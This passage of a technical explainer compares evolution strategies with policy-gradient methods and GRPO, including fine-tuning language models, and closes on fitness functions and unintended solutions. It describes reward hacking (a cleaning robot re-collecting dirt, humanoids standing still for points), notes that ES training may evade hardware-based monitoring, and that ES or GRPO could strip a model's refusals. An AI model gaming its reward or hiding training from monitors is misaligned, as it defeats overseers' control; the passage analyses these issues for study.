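A value function, such as PPO's value model, is another way to reduce the noise. The trainer judges an action by the reward from the next few steps plus a prediction of the remaining reward. This removes the randomness of the later steps, but any error in the prediction enters the gradient. The value function also needs several updates to become accurate again whenever the policy changes, and these are hard to do in parallel.

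The variance argument for ES is therefore clearest when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects and no good value function is available; long episodes alone are not enough.

### The cost of dimension

ES perturbs all d parameters and gets back one number, which it multiplies by ε/σ to estimate the gradient. The expected squared length of ε/σ is d/σ², so the noise grows with the size of the network, though not with the length of the episode. A policy gradient method avoids this because backpropagation calculates exactly how each weight affects the action. The method only has to find by trial how the actions affect the reward, and a simulated robot might have just six torques to choose.

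Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, put the two costs into one comparison. They calculated how many samples are enough to bring the squared length of the gradient down to a tolerance τ, at which point the policy is close to a local optimum or another flat point. Leaving out constants, the results are

Noise in the parameters: d²/τ³

Noise in the actions: p²T⁴/τ⁴

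where p is the number of values that make up one action. The first bound depends on the number of parameters but not on the length of the episode, and the second on the length but not on the parameters. They are equal when d = pT²/√τ, so doubling the episode length quadruples the number of parameters at which the two methods break even.

These formulas can't give a numerical threshold for a real task. They are upper bounds on the number of samples needed, so fewer might suffice. The analysis also assumes a smooth objective and a total reward that stays within fixed limits however long the episode is. The fourth power of T comes from an algorithm that perturbs one action at a random step in each episode. PPO, which uses a value function, may scale quite differently.

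Vemula and colleagues also tested the prediction at both extremes. For the shortest possible episode, they turned handwritten digit recognition into a one-step task, in which a network with 21,840 weights guessed a digit and received +1 or −1. A plain policy gradient method learned faster than random search over the weights, a method that closely resembles ES. In a test on linear regression, the random search got slower as they added inputs, while the policy gradient methods did not.

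They then trained linear policies for two simulated bodies, a swimmer and a running "half-cheetah", with episodes of up to 200 steps. Both methods received the same number of simulator steps at each episode length. Adding noise to the actions worked better for short episodes, and adding it to the parameters worked clearly better for long ones. But the policies were tiny and the action-space method had no value function, so the result is better evidence for the theory than for how ES would compare with PPO.

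### Parameter count and effective dimension

Salimans and colleagues argue that how well ES scales depends on the difficulty of the problem, which can stay the same while the network grows. If it depended only on the number of parameters, ES would be hopeless for large networks. In their example, a linear model predicts y from a feature x as xw. If we include the feature twice, each time with its own weight, the prediction becomes xw₁ + xw₂. This doubles the number of parameters, but the problem is no harder because the prediction depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂.

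ES can be made to behave exactly as before. Each weight receives its own noise, and the sum of two independent perturbations has √2 times the standard deviation of one. Dividing σ by √2 restores the original spread of predictions. Both weights also move at each update, so the learning rate has to be halved. (The paper gives the correction as halving both σ and the learning rate, but the algebra requires halving the variance of the noise, σ², and not its standard deviation.)

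Real networks are more complicated, but on Atari games ES did slightly better on average with the larger of two standard networks. Dailey and colleagues found that a language model's fitness hardly curves in most directions, which also suggests that a larger network need not make ES perform worse.

A larger network still needs smaller noise. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the ES update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of parameters d grows, if the noise scale σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update grows without limit for some smooth functions.

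Even when the effective dimension is low, ES is not a good substitute for a gradient that backpropagation can calculate exactly. In preliminary tests by Salimans and colleagues, ES took up to 1,000 times as long as backpropagation to learn to recognise handwritten digits from labelled examples. Sarkar and colleagues used ES to train a small language model from scratch, with weights stored as 8-bit integers and about a million copies of the model per update. The model beat a transformer of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation with the same batch size, but needed around 180 times as many GPU-hours. Using ES this way might make sense when data are scarce and computing is plentiful.

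### OpenAI's experiments of 2017

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues compared ES with the policy gradient methods of the time, starting with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, on six control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Both methods trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. They ran TRPO for five million simulator steps and measured how many steps ES needed to reach the same scores, averaging the ES learning curves over six runs.

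The first version of the paper also tested TRPO without discounting or a neural value function, its usual ways of reducing variance, and gave it up to 50 million steps to catch up. The later version omits this test, but its ES results are the same. In the table, 1 means as much data as standard TRPO, and lower numbers are better.

| Task | ES, to reach 25% of TRPO's progress | ES, to reach 100% | TRPO without variance reduction, to reach 100% |
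|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 0.58 | 2.85 |
| Hopper | 0.53 | 6.94 | 4.25 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 0.46 | 1.23 | Never reached |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.28 | 0.88 | 1.92 |
| Swimmer | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Walker2d | 0.41 | 7.88 | 7.75 |

ES made the first quarter of the progress with less data than TRPO on every task, but on the two hardest, Hopper and Walker2d, it needed seven to eight times as much data to finish. In the last column, TRPO without discounting or a value function needed roughly as much data as ES on several tasks. This suggests that much of TRPO's advantage came from those two techniques rather than from adding noise to the actions.

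The group trained ES on 51 Atari games and compared the results with published scores for A3C, a policy gradient method that runs many agents in parallel. ES scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. ES used a billion frames per game to A3C's 320 million, but about the same amount of computation, because it needs neither backpropagation nor a value network. In Kangaroo, ES scored 11,200 and A3C 106, whereas in Breakout ES scored 9.5 and A3C 551.6. Because results varied so much between games, the nearly even overall record is a poor guide to which method would suit a new game.

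On 18 cores, ES took about as long as other methods to train the humanoid to a score of 6,000 (11 hours), but on 1,440 cores it took only 10 minutes. With 80 times as many cores, training was 66 times faster, and the total computation rose only from 197 to 240 core-hours. The group found A3C hard to scale up on ordinary cloud machines because its workers have to exchange gradients or parameters instead of scores. ES also produced a wider variety of gaits than TRPO, including walking sideways and backwards.

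A final test varied frame skip, the number of frames for which an Atari agent repeats each action before choosing again. Choosing on every frame instead of every fourth quadruples the number of decisions in the same stretch of play, which by the variance argument should hurt policy gradients but not ES. ES learned Pong in about 100 updates at each setting from one to four frames, as predicted, but the test covered only one game and didn't include a policy gradient method for comparison.

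### Random search on linear policies

In 2018, Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht looked for the simplest method that could solve the MuJoCo tasks. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, they replaced the neural network with linear policies, in which each torque is a weighted sum of the observations. The half-cheetah has 17 observations and 6 torques, so its linear policy has 102 weights, compared with more than 5,500 in OpenAI's network.

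Augmented random search scores mirrored pairs of perturbed policies, as ES does, but uses the raw rewards instead of ranks. It extends basic random search by rescaling each observation using the average and spread of the observations so far, dividing each update by the standard deviation of the rewards, and optionally ignoring perturbations for which both policies in the pair scored badly.

Random search was competitive with much more complicated methods. To reach TRPO's final score on Hopper, random search needed 2 million steps, compared with 4.6 million for TRPO and 31.6 million for ES. It also needed the least data on Swimmer and HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, TRPO needed 4.8 million steps and random search needed 8.1 million. Random search trained the humanoid to a score of 6,000 in a median of 21 minutes on 48 processors, using about a fifteenth of the processor time that ES had needed.

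Mania and colleagues took the scores for rival methods from other groups' papers and chose the settings for random search using the same three random seeds on which they reported results. When they later ran 100 seeds per task, about 70% succeeded, except on Walker2d, where only 20% did. Random search also did not win on every task. After ten million steps on HalfCheetah, it scored 5,024, less than half the score of Soft Actor-Critic, a gradient-based method that reuses old data.

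If 102 weights are enough for a task, then success with a network of 5,500 weights is weak evidence that ES can cope with high-dimensional problems, and equally weak evidence that the task calls for deep reinforcement learning. The effective dimension of these benchmark tasks was probably low.

High scores could also be misleading. The humanoid earns 5 points for every step it stays upright, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000 points, while other researchers had used 2,500 as their threshold for success. Until Mania's group removed this bonus during training, random search kept finding policies that stood still. Recht went further in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), writing that the benchmarks seem to be more about exploiting the simulator's approximations than about learning reasonable ways to walk.

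Mania's group also tested random search on a standard problem from control theory, in which the system responds linearly and the cost is quadratic. Fitting a model of the system and calculating the controller from it required orders of magnitude less data than random search. This model-based approach may be better than either ES or policy gradients when a system's equations are simple enough to estimate.

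### Where ES is preferred now

In robotics, simulation on graphics processors (GPUs) has removed much of the speed advantage that ES had in 2017. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes a gradient-based method that uses massively parallel simulation to train controllers for real humanoids. It calls PPO the de facto standard for training robots in simulation before moving them to the real world. *UniLab* (2026) explains that when the simulator and learner share a GPU, collecting experience and updating the policy can alternate in large batches, which suits PPO. Simulation on CPUs is still workable, so a laboratory with many CPUs does not have to use ES either.

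ES has also benefited from GPUs. Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL, their version of ES whose perturbations take less compute, with the 2017 form on 16 control and game environments. EGGROLL did better on seven, about equally well on seven and worse on two, and it was often much faster. Anyone who chooses ES for a GPU can therefore start with EGGROLL's perturbations.

One current use for ES is to improve a policy that PPO has already trained. Hirschowitz and Ramos (2025), in *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement*, argue that policy gradients become small and noisy once a policy is fairly good. They trained a simulated robot arm to lift a cube, open a drawer and insert a peg, with nine seeds per task. They used PPO for the first 67 to 83% of the simulation budget and ES for the rest, and compared this with using PPO throughout.

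Success averaged 67.2% with PPO alone, 73.7% when ordinary Gaussian ES completed the training, and 85.0% when a version of ES with bounded noise completed it. These averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs. The evidence for the Gaussian version is weak, since its runs had an estimated 56% chance of beating a PPO-only run, with an interval from 40 to 71%. For the bounded version, the chance was 74%, with an interval from 59 to 87%. Hirschowitz and Ramos attribute the bounded version's gain to the limit on the noise, but smaller noise might explain part of it, because by their formula the bounded noise had less than half the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. They had also tuned the settings for the bounded version.

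Robot design divides the work between the two methods more clearly. *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026) uses CMA-ES to search over a compact numerical description of the robot's body. PPO then trains a controller from scratch for each body, and the trained controller's average reward serves as the body's fitness. *Generative Evolutionary Design of Voxel-Based Soft Robots with Provable Optimality* (2026) also evolves bodies and uses PPO for control. The search over bodies has no convenient gradient because each evaluation includes a whole training run, whereas the controller is a neural network that PPO can differentiate.

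ES also remains useful when the policy itself can't be differentiated, for example because it has integer weights or calls a route-planning program. A simulator's lack of derivatives is no reason to prefer ES, and some simulators now provide derivatives. Brax, which *Beyond Speedups* (2026) uses as a benchmark, is differentiable and also runs PPO, random search and ES, so a trainer can compare these methods on the same task.

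### Choosing a method

How long an episode takes can rule ES out, so it makes sense to consider that first. If a physical robot took 50 steps per second and needed as much data as the simulated Walker2d, TRPO's 4.8 million steps would take about 27 hours and ES's 37.9 million nearly nine days, not counting repairs. In a fast simulator, the extra steps might take a few minutes.

ES uses only an episode's total reward, so it loses nothing when the whole reward arrives at the end. But it still fails on sparse rewards if no perturbed copy of the network earns any, as in Montezuma's Revenge. Salimans and colleagues found that taking random actions in that game occasionally gets the first key, while a network with random weights almost never does. In other games, a perturbed network has an advantage over random actions because it behaves consistently for a whole episode instead of jittering in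 place.

| Question | Points towards ES | Points towards policy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| How long are the episodes? | Thousands of decisions, with lasting effects and no reliable value function | Few decisions, or actions whose effects show quickly |
| How sparse is the reward? | One score at the end, which some perturbed copies already earn | Frequent rewards whose timing shows which actions helped, or a rare reward that only random actions reach |
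| What can be differentiated? | The policy has integer weights or non-differentiable parts, or each evaluation contains a whole training run | The policy is an ordinary neural network |
| How many parameters matter? | Few, whatever the size of the network | Many, as when a large network learns a complex task from scratch |
| What does an episode cost? | Little, as in a fast simulator | A lot, as with physical robots or slow simulators |
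| What hardware is available? | Many processors with slow connections, or chips with too little memory for backpropagation | GPUs that can run both the simulator and the learner |

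## Fine-tuning a language model with evolution strategies

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further to adapt it to a narrower task, such as solving maths problems. The model's large number of parameters is a disadvantage for ES, but ES is well suited to rewards that arrive only when the answer is complete, as they usually do here. Since 2025, several groups have found that ES comes close to GRPO in accuracy, though they disagree about which is better. ES also needs much less memory than GRPO.

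### One round of Qiu and colleagues' method

Qiu and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested their method mainly on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. Given 4, 6 and 25 and the target 49, for example, it could answer 25 + 4 × 6. A program can check the answer, so nobody has to write worked solutions.

One round of training, with 30 copies and σ = 0.001, goes as follows:

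1. The main process draws 30 random seeds and divides them among several processes, each of which holds a complete model.
2. A process uses its seed to generate noise, multiplies it by 0.001 and adds it to the weights, one layer at a time.
3. The perturbed model answers the training problems, and its average reward is its fitness.
4. The process regenerates the noise from the seed, subtracts it and moves on to its next seed.
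5. When all 30 copies have a score, the main process converts the scores to z-scores. It regenerates each copy's noise, multiplies it by the copy's z-score and by 0.0005/30, and adds the result to the weights.
6. Every process receives the new weights.

Suppose the noise raised one weight by 0.001 in a copy that scored two standard deviations above average. That copy adds 0.0005 × 2/30, or about 0.00003, to the weight. The other 29 copies contribute similar amounts, some of which cancel out.

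In step 3 the model uses greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable token instead of sampling one at random. A given set of weights then always produces the same answer, so any difference between two copies' scores on the same problems comes from their weights, not from luck in sampling. But many useful changes to the weights don't affect the score. If noise raises the probability of the right token from 20% to 30% while a wrong token stays at 40%, the model still outputs the wrong token.

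Qiu's group used 200 training problems and 500 rounds. If every copy answers every problem in every round, that makes 3 million answers. The method saves memory but has to generate a lot of text.

### Cheaper perturbations: EGGROLL and ESSA

A GPU can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from memory. When it runs an ordinary model, it fetches each weight once and uses it for many answers at once. With standard ES, every copy has different weights, so the GPU can't reuse one copy's weights for the next. Trainers can keep the GPU busy by having each copy answer hundreds of problems, but then they have enough compute for only a small population.

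EGGROLL, the version of ES developed by Sarkar and colleagues, avoids this by giving the noise a simpler structure. Instead of drawing every entry of a noise matrix separately, it draws two thin matrices, A and B, and multiplies them:

E = ABᵀ / √r

For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, A has m rows, B has n rows, and both have r columns. Here r is the rank, and Sarkar's group found that a rank of 1 is enough. A and B are then single columns. If A = (1, −2) and B = (3, 1), the rows of the noise matrix are (3, 1) and (−6, −2). Every entry is still random, but each row is a multiple of every other row.

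A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a size found in models with about eight billion parameters, has 16,777,216 entries. Ordinary noise requires that many random numbers for each copy, while rank-1 noise requires only 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192.

The GPU doesn't have to build the full noise matrix either. If W is the weight matrix and x is the layer's input, the perturbed layer's output at rank 1 is

(W + σE)x = Wx + σA(Bᵀx)

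All copies share W, so the GPU can compute the first term for all of them together. In the second term, Bᵀx is a single number, so each copy adds only about 8,000 multiplications to the 16.8 million needed for Wx.

For billion-parameter models with large populations, this is over a hundred times faster than standard ES and up to 91% as fast as running the unperturbed model. Each answer can now come from a different copy. In one experiment, eight GPUs ran 8,192 copies of a seven-billion-parameter model in parallel. For the small model trained from scratch, a single GPU handled a population of 1,048,576.

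The update can have a rank higher than 1, because the sum of N rank-1 matrices can have a rank as high as N. With at least 4,096 copies, an update can therefore change a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in any direction.

Kaya and Hashemi examined how the simpler noise affects the estimated update. When fitness is locally linear, rank-1 noise at a width of 4096 increases the update's variance by only 0.098%. But the average update need not be the gradient of the smoothed objective, or of any function. They constructed a small example in which the average update pushes the parameters away from a maximum. This happens only when the noise reaches regions where the fitness is far from quadratic, since on a quadratic the average update equals the true gradient at any rank. The problem seems not to be serious in practice, since EGGROLL performs well at rank 1.

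Evaluating each direction once instead of twice matters more. In the same training time, Kaya and Hashemi's version beat EGGROLL on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by 2.9, 14.1 and 7.9 percentage points for models of 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

ESSA, which Korotyshova and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches over fewer parameters. As Sarkar and colleagues describe it, the trainer first fits adapters, small low-rank matrices added to the weights, to worked examples. A standard decomposition then splits each adapter into a set of fixed directions and a strength for each direction. CMA-ES, which can't handle billions of parameters, adjusts only the strengths, and an adapter of rank 16 has 16 of them. ESSA performed about as well as GRPO on maths benchmarks in much less time. However, it needs worked examples, and CMA-ES can't add directions that are missing from the fitted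 adapters.

### Accuracy compared with GRPO

In Qiu and colleagues' Countdown experiments, ES beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 test puzzles that each model solved. Each GRPO figure is for the best of the four variants tested on that model.

| Model | Before training | PPO | Best GRPO variant | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
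| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All methods scored the same number of answers during training, and ES used the same settings for every model. The GRPO results, however, depended heavily on the software. On the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO solved 13.9% of puzzles with one implementation and 27.8% with another, called VERL, while ES solved 37.3%. The two GRPO results differ by more than the VERL and ES results do. Qiu's group tried four combinations of settings for the first implementation but ran VERL, which was usually better, with its defaults. More tuning might have closed part of the gap between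 VERL and ES.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, also used VERL but came to a different conclusion. They trained two small models on Countdown and three sets of maths problems, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. The exception was Llama 3.2 on GSM8K, where ES scored 55.2% and GRPO 53.8%.

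Both groups trained the one-billion-parameter Llama model on Countdown and got similar results with ES, 16.8% for Qiu's group and 15.2% for Abdi's. Their results on this model conflict over GRPO, which scored 14.9% for Qiu's group and 37.6% for Abdi's. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Abdi's group got higher scores than Qiu's with both methods (53.0% for ES and 56.4% for GRPO). This may be partly because Abdi's group reported peak accuracy on validation problems during training, while Qiu's group tested each model after a fixed amount of training.

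On harder maths, Qiu's group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ES and compared three saved versions of it with published models that others had trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems each one solved.

| Benchmark | Before training | SimpleRL-Zero (GRPO) | Oat-Zero (a GRPO variant) | OpenReasoner-Zero (PPO) | ES, three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 20.0, 33.3, 20.0 |
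| Minerva Math | 8.8 | 27.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 | 32.4, 33.1, 32.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 17.5 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 44.4 | 40.0, 39.7, 41.2 |
| AMC | 43.4 | 53.0 | 62.7 | 42.2 | 62.7, 59.0, 54.2 |
| MATH-500 | 53.0 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 78.0, 76.6, 80.6 |

The ES versions averaged between 45.6% and 48.3% on the five benchmarks, compared with 45.1% for SimpleRL-Zero and 49.6% for Oat-Zero. ES is clearly competitive, but the table isn't enough to rank the methods, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 20.0% and 33.3% is four problems, and OpenReasoner-Zero was trained on different data.

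ES also raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5% and a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the ARC-AGI puzzles from 0.2% to 29.5%. Qiu's group did not report reinforcement learning results for either task.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, by Hoy, Wang and Pan, compares ES with GRPO on Countdown, maths, chemistry questions and reading comprehension, using a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After 300 rounds, ES scored higher than GRPO on all four tasks (78.6% against 74.5% on Countdown, for example). After 100 rounds, it scored higher on three but much lower on chemistry (68.1% against 74.9%).

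However, Hoy's group estimates that ES used 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO in 100 rounds and 11 times as much in 300. ES also generated about 600,000 answers in 100 rounds, compared with roughly 40,000 for GRPO. The smallest leads may also be due to chance. When the group repeated the Countdown training with three random seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was 4.9 points for GRPO and 0.7 for ES.

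When *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* gave ES and GRPO the same number of arithmetic operations, both improved, and GRPO improved more on average. GRPO also did better than ordinary ES in the newest comparison, *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), averaging 73.3% accuracy on GSM8K across five models, compared with 72.1% for ES. Weighting problems by difficulty and returning to selected problems later raised the ES average to 73.5%.

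GPUs can run a model more efficiently than they can train it by backpropagation, so evolution strategies can do more arithmetic in the same time. Sarkar and colleagues gave both methods the same GPU and training time on Countdown, and EGGROLL reached 35% while GRPO reached 23%. They used RWKV, a language model whose memory use stays fixed as the text grows, and the GPU had room for 1,024 parallel answers with EGGROLL but only 64 with GRPO. In a standard transformer, memory use grows with every token, which reduces the advantage. On Qwen transformers, EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO.

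| Comparison | Model size, in billions of parameters | What both methods shared | Accuracy with one answer per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, Countdown | 0.5 to 8 | Number of answers scored | ES ahead on all seven models |
| Abdi and colleagues | 1 and 1.5 | Batch size and number of answers per problem | GRPO ahead in seven of eight tests |
| *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* | 4 | Training problems, but ES used more computation | ES ahead on three of four tasks, or on all four after more rounds |
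| *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* | 1.5 to 7 | Arithmetic operations | GRPO improved more on average |
| Sarkar and colleagues, RWKV models | 1.5 and 7 | GPUs and training time | ES ahead |

These results suggest that well-tuned GRPO is slightly more accurate than ES for the same amount of arithmetic, but that ES can do better when it uses the hardware more efficiently. ES also seems to need less tuning, which helps people who can't run GRPO many times, even if an expert could get better results with GRPO.

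### Several attempts at each problem

So far, accuracy has meant the chance that a single answer is right. When a program can check answers, a user can also generate several and keep one that passes. Pass@K is the share of problems for which at least one of K answers is correct. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@5 of 97%. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both.

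GRPO can move a model towards the second pattern because it makes successful answers more likely. Probability gradually concentrates on approaches that already work often, and the model samples rarer correct approaches less often.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* tested this by training three models on GSM8K with each method. With 16 and with 32 attempts, GRPO left the model worse than before training in 15 of 18 comparisons. On average, ES improved results with 1, 16 and 32 attempts, and it beat GRPO with 16 and 32. The averages followed the same pattern for a fourth model trained on harder problems.

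*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares ES on maths benchmarks with leading models trained by reinforcement learning. According to the summary in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, the result was similar: ES solved more problems when many attempts were allowed, while the reinforcement-learning models levelled off earlier and sometimes fell behind the original model.

One proposed reason is that ES trains with a varied population. Suppose one copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another solves it 10% of the time. Taking one answer from each gives a 91% chance of at least one success, while taking two answers from a model that succeeds 50% of the time gives only 75%. But the user receives a single model, not the population. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* proves that this model has a higher pass@K than its predecessor if the better copies improve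 the success rate by enough and the update preserves most of that improvement. It does not prove that real updates always meet these conditions.

GRPO also improved single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) more than ES did, so some of its narrowing may come from training further towards that goal. A fairer test would stop GRPO when it reaches the same pass@1 as ES. For a trainer who wants high pass@1 with less narrowing, the same paper proposes spending half the updates on each method, in either order.

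Another option is to reward pass@K directly. ES needs only one score for a copy's whole set of answers, so the score can measure a property of the set rather than of any single answer. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to optimise pass@K this way. Cognizant AI Lab's *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026) describes another use, training models to report high confidence when they are right and low confidence when they are wrong. In models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, this training reduced the overlap between the confidence levels for right and wrong answers.

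### Why 30 copies can be enough

Dailey and colleagues say small populations succeed partly because fitness hardly curves in most directions in parameter space. Liang and colleagues (2026) propose that this is because only a small number of directions matter to a fine-tuning task. Cognizant AI Lab, which employs Qiu, Dailey and some of Liang's co-authors, reports evidence for this from both toy problems and large models.

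Suppose only ten directions affect the score of a model with seven billion parameters. A random perturbation moves each copy by about σ along each of the ten, no matter how many other directions there are. The copy's score depends only on those ten random movements, so ES can estimate how to improve the score about as well as if the model had ten parameters. The update's random movement in the other directions doesn't affect the score on the task, but it may affect other abilities, which is why forgetting is a concern.

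The explanation would fail if a copy had to move in almost exactly one direction to score better. A random perturbation in billions of dimensions almost never points that way, so all 30 copies would receive the same score.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* supports the idea by measuring how far the weights moved. In two models, the squared distance was within 4% of what it would have been with flat fitness, so the task can have constrained only a small share of the directions.

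Early in training, the method might instead work because a finished language model has so many better models nearby that 30 random copies usually include some. This can't explain later progress, when all 30 copies can be worse than their parent while the parent continues to improve. To investigate how such poor copies can still be useful, Dailey and colleagues scored a partly trained model at several distances along each of 300 random directions. Directions that did relatively well at long distances also tended to do well at short ones, even where every long step made the model worse. A copy's score can therefore help choose the direction of a short step even when the copy is worse than its parent.

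Small populations seem to work well only when training starts from an already trained model, at least for language. When Sarkar and colleagues trained their small language model from scratch, a population of two did much worse than larger populations that saw the same data.

The type of reward also changes how many copies ES needs. Cho and Han note that some researchers have succeeded with a single direction per update, while others have needed about 30. The first group used cross-entropy, a score based on how much probability the model gives to a reference answer. Almost any change to the weights changes that score slightly, so copies rarely tie. The second group used right-or-wrong rewards, which often give copies the same score.

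Ties explain only part of the difference, since Cho and Han's runs with two mirrored pairs worked once they replaced z-scores with raw scores. They limit this conclusion to models that can already solve a fair share of the problems.

### Hardware, quantised models and scattered machines

The weights of a seven-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Training them all by backpropagation requires another 14 gigabytes for the gradient, 56 gigabytes for the two four-byte running averages that the optimiser Adam keeps for each weight, and more for intermediate results. Qiu and colleagues' method needs only the weights, the noise for one layer and some working memory for generating text, so a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes could be enough.

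The memory saving can determine whether a run is possible. Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies to train a 14-billion-parameter RWKV model for 12 hours on 32 GPUs, where GRPO was infeasible because Adam requires too much memory. The model's accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and from 7% to 33% on AIME 2025.

GRPO users can also save memory by training only small adapters, a technique called LoRA, so comparing ES with full-parameter GRPO exaggerates how much memory ES saves. Sun and colleagues report that their version of ES takes less time and memory than GRPO with LoRA, even though it trains every weight.

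A run that needs little memory can still need a lot of computation. A single GPU might take a very long time to generate 3 million answers, and Sarkar's group used 128 GPUs to train a seven-billion-parameter model on hard maths problems.

ES can also train quantised models, whose weights are rounded to a small set of values to save memory. With 8-bit weights, for example, each weight is a whole number from −127 to 127 multiplied by a scale factor. Backpropagation has trouble with these models because rounding has no useful derivative. ES can score them like any other model, but its updates can be too small to change the rounded weights. If each update would move a weight by 0.3 of the gap between neighbouring values, rounding returns the weight to its old value every time.

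The method Cognizant AI Lab describes carries the lost fractions forward until they add up to a whole step. It uses stored random seeds to avoid keeping a high-precision record for every weight. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to repair a seven-billion-parameter model that they had quantised to 8 bits. The quantised model could not solve any of the GSM8K problems they tested. After they trained it to match the original model's output probabilities, it could again solve some of them.

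ES also needs very little communication between machines. After a round with 30 copies, they have to exchange only the seeds and 30 scores, and the scores take up 120 bytes at four bytes each. A full gradient for a seven-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes. ES could therefore run on machines with ordinary internet connections, and Qiu and colleagues suggest spreading it across data centres. Their program sends the new weights to every process, which would be slow over long distances. Each machine could instead rebuild the update from the seeds and scores, as Salimans and colleagues' workers did in 2017. Each site would still need enough memory for the whole model.

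### Who can modify a model

Qiu and colleagues expect ES to open fine-tuning to people without expert knowledge, because the user only has to score the model's attempts at a task. They think this is mostly good for safety because ES is less prone to reward hacking, so a model fine-tuned by a non-expert is less likely to lose its ethical guardrails by accident. Their experiments did not measure guardrails, and the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse. Someone who wants a model to stop refusing harmful requests could use either ES or GRPO to reward it for complying.

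ES requires adding noise to a model's weights, so a customer who can only send prompts can't use it to modify a closed model. The developer therefore still controls who can use ES by deciding whether to release the weights. Once the weights are public, people can already modify the model on modest hardware with LoRA, so ES only makes this easier.

ES may make training harder to detect by observing hardware. Large memory requirements and heavy traffic between GPUs are signs of training by backpropagation, but ES produces neither. Its workload looks much like that of a company answering users' questions, and Sarkar and colleagues note that EGGROLL runs as fast as systems that serve many adapters from one model. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, and a test on real monitoring tools could check it. A limit on total computation would still apply to ES, since it has to generate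 so many answers.

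## Writing the fitness function and catching unintended solutions

The fitness score is the only information ES receives about a task, so training doesn't optimize for anything the designer wants but leaves out of the score. A policy can therefore score highly by doing the task well or by doing something else that earns points.

### How ES arrives at solutions nobody planned

Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for each piece of dirt it picks up. One copy picks up 100 pieces and stops. Another picks up ten, then drops the last piece and picks it up again 200 times. ES gives the second copy more weight because it receives only the two totals, 100 and 210. A policy gradient method would reinforce the same trick, but it stores the reward for every step, so a trainer can look up where the points came from. An ES worker returns only the total unless someone programs it to log more.

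Perturbed copies also behave consistently for a whole episode, which makes some loopholes easier to reach. Suppose a loophole gives reward only if the agent makes an unusual choice 20 times in a row. An agent that makes this choice at random half the time will complete the sequence about once in a million attempts. A copy whose weights always produce that choice will complete it every time, so ES can find the loophole with a single perturbation that produces such weights.

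This advantage shrinks if each repetition earns points on its own, because a policy gradient method can then learn the habit one step at a time. Consistency can also hurt ES, as it did with the first key in Montezuma's Revenge.

Separate runs can settle on different strategies. Salimans and colleagues found that their humanoids learned different gaits, which they attribute to the runs reaching different local optima. In Seaquest, their agent learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, but most of the agents that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained never did. Inspecting a single run therefore shows only one of the solutions that the fitness function allows.

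### A loophole must exist, and the search must reach it

An unintended solution appears only if the fitness function gives it a high score and the search finds it. Designers can close a loophole by changing the fitness function. Whether a search finds a remaining loophole depends on the algorithm, the starting point, the length of training and chance.

The fitness function includes every setting that affects the total reward, even those that look like technical details. For example, researchers who train agents on Atari games sometimes clip the rewards so that no event counts for more than one point. If landing on a platform earns 25 points and killing an enemy earns 500, clipping reduces the value of a kill from 20 landings to one.

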